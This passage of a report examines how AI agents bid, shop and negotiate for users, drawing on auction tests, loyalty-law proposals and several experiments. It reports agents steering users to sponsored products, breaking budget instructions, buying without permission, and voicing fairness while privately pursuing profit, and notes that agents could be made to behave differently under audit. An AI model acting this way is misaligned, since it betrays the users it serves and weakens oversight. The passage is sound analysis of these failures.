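where n is the number of agents. The factor of 2 arises because the update can lower the payoff from honesty and raise the payoff from a lie, each by up to LnΔ.

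If there are two agents, L is 1, and each update changes bids by at most 50 cents, then each update can add as much as $2. A tester who puts a $6 margin on the certificate can wait through three updates and must test again at the fourth. The amount of testing needed then depends on how much the agents change, not how often.

This rule is difficult to apply. In an ordinary first-price auction, one extra cent can decide who wins, so a small change in a bid can cause a large change in the payoff. The condition that small changes in a bid have small effects is more plausible for average payoffs when rivals' bids are spread out. The tester also needs to know the most that any possible report could change any bid. For an agent that reads free text, finding that maximum is as hard as finding the best lie.

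### What the test leaves out

An agent can pass the test perfectly while working for someone other than its user. A shopping agent that always buys the sponsored product passes because its user can't gain anything by lying to it, as with the agent that always bids 10.

An agent can also fail the test without any conflict of interest. GPT-4o, for instance, had no stake in the price but overbid because it chose badly. Dube says the gain from lying measures an agent's misalignment, but that gain can't distinguish a wrong goal from poor skill. Dube recognises that finding out which objective an agent pursues is a separate problem, and calls it the most consequential one the theory leaves open.

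Salvi and colleagues' design suggests a partial test of the agent's objective. An auditor could mark a random 20% of products as sponsored and give the agent 1,000 typical requests. If sponsorship doesn't influence the agent, it should choose a sponsored product 200 times, give or take 25. A result of 300 would be strong evidence that sponsorship influences it. The auditor doesn't have to decide which product was best for the user, but the test detects only the influences that the auditor thinks to vary.

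An equivalent check on an autobidder would compare the sales it bought with the most the same budget could have bought. In the example with a $500 budget, the new agent bought 50 sales when 100 were available. The advertiser can't make that comparison because it doesn't see the auctions the agent skipped. In both cases the auditor needs access that only the supplier can give, and a supplier that knew about the test could make the agent behave differently during it.

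Until such checks exist, users can limit what they reveal. Dube suggests telling an agent only what it needs to choose the best action. An advertiser that is happy with a cost of $5 per sale has little reason to tell Google that it would accept $10. But an agent that hasn't been told the user would pay more may miss a purchase that is still worthwhile at a higher price.

### A legal duty of loyalty

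People who act for someone else usually owe that person a duty of loyalty. A lawyer, for example, must put a client's interests ahead of their own. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that this duty doesn't automatically extend to AI agents in the United States. The law treats software as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the software can't owe a duty. The company behind it probably doesn't owe one either, because an agency relationship would require the user to directly control the company's actions.

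They want Congress to impose the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare. It would apply only while an agent acts on a user's behalf and only to the task the user delegated. The companies would have four obligations:

- Disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent.
- Prevent the agent from steering users to the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
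- Use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses.
- Get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Disclosure is the least intrusive of these, but Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that it is enough by itself. It helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to, and users often can't see which options the agent rejected. The e-book experiment supports their doubt, since more than half of the participants chose a sponsored title despite a warning and labels. Disclosure served attentive advertisers reasonably well in the case of Google's change, however, because they learned about it two months in advance and could respond by changing one number.

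A duty not to steer would go further, but courts would have to decide what counts as materially undermining a user's interests. The operator of the e-book chatbot could argue that the chatbot harmed nobody, because people who followed its advice kept their books about as often as everyone else. The user could answer that the chatbot gave biased advice while appearing impartial, and that many more people would have chosen something else without that advice. The outcome might depend on whether the law requires proof of harm. In traditional agency law, a lawyer who uses a client's information for personal gain breaches their duty to the client even if the client loses nothing.

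Companies might also object that they owe duties to their shareholders. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that firms in healthcare and finance already balance those duties against duties to patients and clients. A harder problem is that referral fees may pay for agents that users get for free. If a duty of loyalty reduced that income, some suppliers might start charging users, who would have to decide whether unbiased advice was worth paying for.

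Enforcement is difficult because users seldom notice disloyalty and lose little each time. If an agent overcharges a million people by $5 each, the total harm is $5 million, but nobody has much reason to sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want regulators involved, and would require companies to report incidents in which an agent caused financial damage or seriously departed from its instructions. Audits could help find subtle steering that no one had noticed, which incident reports would miss.

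In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) is more cautious about monitoring. He argues that the usual remedies for disloyal agents, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might not work on software that acts at great speed and scale and whose decisions people can't interpret. An auditor can get around part of this problem by testing whether sponsorship affects an agent's purchases, which doesn't require knowing how the model reaches its decisions. The software's speed also lets an auditor run thousands of trials, which wouldn't be possible with a human adviser. Kolt also calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities more visible and to assign liability for them.

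As of August 2026, the United States had no federal law requiring AI agents to be loyal to their users. Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act in June, but it was still a discussion draft. It would require suppliers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and forbid agents from benefiting themselves at the user's expense. State laws mostly covered narrower uses of AI. Colorado had passed a broader law, but in May, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with one that mainly requires transparency.

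The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its cases against AI companies have mostly concerned false advertising, such as exaggerated claims about an "AI lawyer", and it is unclear when the agency would treat a biased recommendation as unfair. Its guidelines also call for disclosure of connections that could affect the credibility of an endorsement. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should apply to agents in theory, but don't know whether regulators will enforce them when an agent buys something without showing the user a recommendation.

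The European Union's Digital Markets Act prohibits certain large platforms from favouring their own products, which is one way an agent can fail to serve its user. The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk according to their intended use. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that this approach can miss an agent that quietly favours products that earn its supplier a commission.

Their proposal would do little for the advertisers in Google's case, at least initially. It concerns consumers in high-stakes settings, while most advertisers are businesses, and Google disclosed its plans. Those advertisers must rely on their contracts, general law and their own checks of their results. An advertiser that recorded its costs before August 17 can see how much they have risen since, but it can't tell from that record alone how much of the increase the new bidding caused.

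## How language-model agents bargain and shop

A language-model agent may get its user a poor deal because it agrees too readily, bargains weakly, or lacks information about what the user wants. An agent that agrees too readily has the wrong aim, since it pursues agreement instead of the user's surplus, while a weak bargainer may have the right aim but lacks skill. Each fault leaves different evidence. An agent that agrees too readily closes deals it should refuse, a weak bargainer pays more than it had to, and a poorly informed agent may get a good price for the wrong item.

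### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment with real goods. In December 2025, the company, which develops the Claude models, ran a market for a week among 69 employees in its San Francisco office:

1. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate.
2. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for a separate agent for each person, with a budget of $100.
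3. Software called on the agents at random in a chat channel, where each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal.
4. The agents bargained in ordinary language and never consulted their users.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees exchanged their goods according to the deals in one of the all-Opus markets, but they learned which market counted only after completing a survey. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about five per person.

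The two mixed markets show how much the choice of model mattered. The p-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good:

| Measure | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
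| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| User's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model gained its user roughly 12% or 13% on each deal. Some differences were much larger. A Haiku agent asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and came down to $35, while an Opus agent asked $60 for the same ruby and several buyers bid it up to $65. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

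Haiku's users got worse prices and fewer deals than Opus's users. Weaker bargaining explains this better than eagerness to agree, which should have led to more deals at worse prices. But the price estimates cover only completed sales, and Anthropic warns that they may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The comparison also can't show whether both models were somewhat too eager, because it measures them against each other, not against the best result a user could have had.

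### What the users noticed

After the trading, the employees saw and rated the results of all four markets. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the deals Opus made for them and 11 preferred Haiku's. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

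The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. With only 28 people, a 17 to 11 split is consistent with a true preference for Opus anywhere from about 41% to 78%. The average fairness score could also be near 4 because deals that were unfair in opposite directions cancelled out. And the employees ranked everything an agent had bought and sold, so someone could sensibly prefer purchases that cost a few dollars more if they liked the items better.

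The short interview made it difficult for agents to choose the right things. The agent that bought the duplicate snowboard mentioned earlier must have used Opus, since the exchange of goods followed an all-Opus market. Its choice suited its user's taste, but it had no information that he already owned the same snowboard. One more question could have prevented the purchase, whereas better bargaining would only have lowered the price.

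### Instructions to bargain hard

Some employees asked their agents to be pleasant, because they would be trading with colleagues. Others wanted them to start low and negotiate hard. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for the higher asking prices, Anthropic found a gain of about $1, which could be due to chance. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid 56 cents more on average than other buyers, which could also be due to chance.

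The agents did follow instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to write like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so in every listing and offer. An instruction to be tough may therefore have changed how the agents wrote without changing how much they conceded. The agents may also have already been bargaining as well as they could, in which case asking for more effort wouldn't help.

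This part of the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The p-value for buyers was 0.778, which implies a margin of error of almost $4. Asking for hard bargaining might therefore have saved buyers $3 per purchase, more than they gained from having Opus. Anthropic also didn't assign the instructions at random, and the people who wanted tough agents may have differed in other ways. Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which the way people instructed their agents did affect the results.

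### Budgets and overpayment

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested what happens when the instructions contain a budget. Nine models bought and sold electronics, vehicles and houses among themselves. (This is a different team from the one that tested auction formats.) The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

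Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's instructions were to get the lowest possible price, refuse anything over the budget and avoid revealing the budget unless necessary. The researchers set five budgets for each product. For a product with a list price of $1,000 and a wholesale cost of $700, they would be:

| Budget | In the example | What the buyer should do |
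|---|---|---|
| 120% of the list price | $1,200 | Bargain for less than $1,000 |
| List price | $1,000 | Bargain for less than $1,000 |
| Midway between list price and cost | $850 | Pay no more than $850 |
| Wholesale cost | $700 | Pay no more than $700 |
| 80% of wholesale cost | $560 | Walk away, unless the seller will take a loss |

Buyer agents never exceeded the two highest budgets, but they sometimes exceeded the lower ones, where they had to turn down offers that their users couldn't afford. The overall breach rate was 11.8% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, 6.3% for GPT-3.5 and 0.4% for GPT-4o mini. Even o3, which won the largest discounts, had a breach rate of 2.7%. Seller agents sometimes sold below cost, especially to buyers with the lowest budget.

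A generous budget led to a different problem. With 120% of the list price to spend, several of the buyers sometimes paid more than the list price. In the conversations that the researchers read, this often happened in four steps:

1. The seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend.
2. The buyer revealed the budget, despite the instruction.
3. The seller made an offer close to that figure.
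4. The buyer accepted without objecting.

In the example, the buyer might pay $1,150 for a product with a list price of $1,000. An agent whose goal is any deal within the budget has no reason to refuse. The win-seeking agent in the auction example treated its budget the same way. The more capable models in the study, including o3, GPT-4.1 and both DeepSeek models, never paid more than the list price.

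Buyers with larger budgets also won smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the highest and lowest. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to early settlement, because buyers with plenty of money tended to accept the first offer within their budget. But part of the gap comes from the budget limits themselves, since a buyer with $850 to spend on the $1,000 product needs a discount of at least 15% to make a permitted deal. Comparing budgets of $1,000 and $1,200 is a better test of effort, since neither forces the buyer to get a discount.

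Some buyers failed in the opposite way, by asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its final one, until the negotiation reached its limit of 30 rounds. This happened most with weaker models on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which also exceeded its budget at the highest rate. An agent biased toward agreement would have taken the seller's final price. A model that overspends in some negotiations and can't end others seems to have trouble following instructions in general.

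Zhu and colleagues also measured how much money users lose by having a weaker agent, comparing weaker models with a pair of DeepSeek-R1 agents in the 39 negotiations that every tested pairing completed. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, while weaker sellers accepted prices 7% to 14% lower. The sellers' figure is a drop in price, though the researchers describe it as a loss of earnings, and the drop in profit can be much larger. For example, if a product cost the seller $700, accepting $860 instead of $1,000 reduces the profit from $300 to $160.

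### Deals that lose money

Newer models are much better at refusing a bad deal, at least when the terms are explicit. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on supply contracts. A shop buys goods from a manufacturer, and their agents must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells for $60 in the shop. Only the shop's agent knows whether average demand will be 40 units or 80. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and neither side earns anything if they fail to agree.

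In the main test, each model negotiated against a copy of itself 240 times. Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium from economic theory, in which both sides bargain as well as possible given what they know:

| Models | Agreement | Share of attainable surplus | Average rounds | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0% |
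| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| All nine | 98.9% | 95.4% | 2.98 | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 1.25 | 0% |

A profitable deal was possible in every negotiation, so agents that served their users perfectly would have agreed every time. The agreement rate of 98.9% is therefore not a sign of eagerness to agree. Deals that lose money would be better evidence of that, because both agents had instructions to reject them.

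The buyer has to do a harder calculation than the seller to recognise such a deal. Suppose average demand is 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and the buyer orders 40. Demand will sometimes be lower, so the buyer can expect to sell only about 36 units, for roughly $2,160. The units cost $1,200 to make, so both sides can expect a profit from any payment between $1,200 and $2,160. A buyer that assumes it will sell all 40 expects $2,400 and may agree to pay $2,300, losing about $140 on average.

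Of the 138 deals that lost money, the buyer lost in 109 and the seller in 29. A model that accepted any price to reach agreement should have made bad deals about as often in either role. The imbalance suggests that many of the errors were arithmetic mistakes. Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's bad deals were as a buyer, but Qwen2.5-14B sold at a loss in 10% of its negotiations. A seller only has to multiply the quantity by $30, so difficult arithmetic is a less convincing explanation for those losses. Liang and Xu point out that an agent might also have skipped the check or ignored the instruction, and their data aren't enough to separate these causes.

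Those two models accounted for nearly all the bad deals. They were the only models tested that don't reason step by step before answering, but they were also among the oldest, so their age may explain some of the difference. A separate program that calculates each side's profit before a contract takes effect would catch these mistakes whatever their cause.

The agents lost most of the missing surplus in deals that were profitable for both sides but set the wrong quantity. These deals account for 2.9 percentage points of the 4.6-point shortfall, failed negotiations for 1.1, and deals that lost money for 0.6. Sellers that opened the talks didn't know the demand, and they proposed about 60 units on average. If a buyer with average demand of 40 accepts 60, the two sides together gain about $595, compared with $960 for an order of 40.

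### Holding out

The agents took more than twice as many rounds to agree as they would in equilibrium, and the strongest models took the most. This also suggests that the agents weren't mainly trying to reach agreement, since they would then have had little reason to hold out. GPT-5.2 did well by waiting. When it sold to the smaller GPT-5 mini, the talks lasted 2.46 rounds and it earned $931 on average. With the roles reversed, they lasted 2.03 rounds and GPT-5 mini earned $680.

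Delay had a cost in the experiment, but only because the instructions assigned one. Each agent had a discount factor δ, and a profit of π agreed in round τ counted as

δ^(τ − 1) × π

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first. With this discounting, the agents obtained 66.2% of the attainable surplus, compared with 96.4% in the equilibrium. A round between two language models takes seconds, so a real firm would lose far less from delay unless people had to approve each offer.

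Liang and Xu cite a 2026 study by Kirshner and others that found language-model agents were more inclined to agree than human negotiators, which made the deals more efficient but could also make them more unequal. An agent can hold out longer than theory recommends and still give in sooner than a person would, because people don't bargain at the theoretical optimum either.

### Who gets the surplus

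An agent that reaches good deals may still leave most of the gain to the other side. Liang and Xu had the three flagship models negotiate with one another in both roles, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement. The last two columns of the table give each model's average share of the surplus against the other two:

| Model | Buyer's share against a copy of itself | Its share when buying from the others | Its share when selling to the others |
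|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.9% | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | About 60% | 27.3% |

Qwen3-Max gave away most of the surplus as a seller, even to a copy of itself, but as a buyer it did better than GPT-5.2. Its problem was therefore specific to selling, since a general eagerness to agree would have weakened it in both roles. The problem also affected the quantities traded. When Qwen3-Max sold to GPT-5.2, the two sides obtained 91.9% of the attainable surplus, compared with over 98% when GPT-5.2 was the seller. A firm that tests an agent only as a buyer could badly misjudge how it sells.

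The agents also divided the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13% of the surplus, but buyers in the main test got 40%. When delay hurt the seller more, the buyer's equilibrium share was 91%, but buyers got 71%. In both cases, the user in the stronger position got less than they could have, though the deal was profitable and would not have looked wrong.

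This might reflect a preference for fair outcomes, which would mean the agents had the wrong aim. They might also have stayed near the middle because they couldn't work out how strong their position was. The agents' text doesn't help much in deciding between these explanations. Liang and Xu used a language model to classify it and found cases where an agent appealed to fairness in its messages while its private reasoning was about its own profit.

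The user can influence the split by changing the discount factor in the agent's instructions, which states how patient the user is. In the main test, all the factors together explained only 15% of the variation in the split, and stated patience accounted for 90% of that explained part. A user could claim to be more patient than they are, much as the firm in the earlier example gained by understating its costs to its own agent. But Liang and Xu told both agents both discount factors, whereas a real counterparty might never hear the user's claim and wouldn't have to believe it.

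### Taking the first offer

Agents can also settle too soon when they have several sellers to choose from. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market where customers' agents deal with businesses' agents, the customers' agents were biased towards the first offer.

Such a bias can cost the user money. Suppose an item is worth $200 to the user, and each seller's price is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $200. An agent that accepts the first offer pays $150 on average, leaving the user a surplus of $50. If it took the cheapest of three offers, it would pay $125 on average, and the surplus would rise to $75. With ten offers, the surplus would be about $91. Software can compare ten offers with almost no time or effort, so a human shopper's reasons for stopping early mostly don't apply. If many agents accept the first offer, sellers will also gain more from replying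 quickly than from lowering their prices.

The agent may take the first offer because it tends to finish the task as early as possible, or because it gives too much weight to whatever it reads first. A developer could test which by showing the agent all the offers at once in random order. If it still chose the offer at the top of the list too often, that would suggest a reading bias, since a tendency to finish early should not favour any position in the list.

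### Buying before asking enough

In Anthropic's market, users described what they wanted before their agents began. In Visa's shopping test, mentioned earlier for its low success rate, the agent has to find out much of this itself. Visa (2026) had 22 models attempt 15 shopping tasks three times each, for 990 attempts in all. In one task, a customer who wants a television mentions a brand that a relative recommended and a membership with a supplier. The agent has to ask about everything else, including the budget and the video format of the family's recordings.

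To pass, an agent had to discover every requirement and then make the right decision, including buying nothing when no product was suitable. The models failed 42.8% of the attempts. The best passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%.

In 54% of the failures, the agent went ahead with a purchase. Some of these purchases may have been suitable, because Visa also fails an agent that buys a suitable product without having discovered all the requirements, so that lucky guesses don't count. Visa's announcement doesn't separate lucky guesses from unsuitable purchases. Both involve buying too early, but only an unsuitable purchase leaves the customer with a product they can't use.

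The five models that discovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their attempts, and the five that discovered the fewest passed 44.4%. Some of this difference comes from the test's design, because an agent can't pass without discovering the requirements. Models that ask better questions may also be better at other things. The five most expensive models passed 67.1% of their attempts, compared with 50.2% for the five cheapest.

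The repeated attempts are better evidence of why the models failed. Models passed all three attempts at a task in only 34.2% of model-task pairs, and the totals imply that at least a third of pairs included both a pass and a failure. A model with a fixed wrong goal would tend to fail a given task every time, so many of these failures probably came from unreliable execution, such as omitting a question the same model had asked on another attempt.

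However, asking more questions isn't always enough. In *EComAgentBench*, models that asked the customer questions early nearly always finished the task, but they did no better on the hidden requirements than models that mainly searched. Almost every model read the customer's profile but failed to use what it contained. Implicit requirements made agents less accurate, but adding more explicit ones did not.

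### Telling the explanations apart

The CoShop experiment kept the agent and the products the same and changed only what the agent knew about the customer's preferences, which is the clearest way to test the user's part in a poor purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right item far less often when it had to learn those preferences in conversation than when it had the full list. Bargaining can't explain the gap, because nobody bargained. For shopping without negotiation, the best-supported explanation for poor purchases is that the agent knows too little about what the customer wants, although failing to find out is partly a lack of skill on the agent's part.

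Differences in what the agents knew about their users can't explain the weaker model's worse prices in Project Deal, because each user's two agents worked from the same interview. The weaker model also made fewer deals, and the two results together point to weak bargaining. Even a strong model can have much room to improve, as Liu and colleagues' training experiment shows. GPT-5.4 closed almost the same share of deals as their trained buyer but won only about half as much of the bargaining range, because it conceded far more than was needed to reach agreement. It might have misjudged the seller or given too much weight to closing the deal, and the results fit both explanations.

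An agent's eagerness is easiest to see when the right decision is to do nothing. Zhu and colleagues tested this with their lowest budget, where an agent only had to compare two numbers to decide correctly, but the models were old. Shimizu and colleagues tested it more recently with cases about shopping without permission. The models sometimes bought an item after noting that necessary information was missing, so ignorance of the gap doesn't explain those purchases.

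The wording of the task was part of the cause. The instructions in that experiment told the models that the user didn't want unnecessary interruptions and that a recommendation alone would leave the task unfinished. When Shimizu and colleagues asked only for a suggestion, the models stopped at a recommendation and the problem was no longer visible. Some of the tendency to buy therefore comes from the instructions, and a developer could reduce it by stating that declining to buy also completes the task.

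A developer could measure any remaining bias toward closing deals by giving the agent a series of final offers. Suppose the agent knows that an item is worth $200 to its user, and a seller offers it at a fixed price. An agent that seeks only the user's surplus accepts any price below $200 and refuses any price above it. One that counts each deal as worth an extra $15 accepts prices up to $215, so the developer can find the size of the bonus by subtracting $200 from the highest price the agent accepts. If the agent stops at $200 but pays $180 in open bargaining to a seller who would have taken $120, it is pursuing the user's surplus but bargaining poorly.
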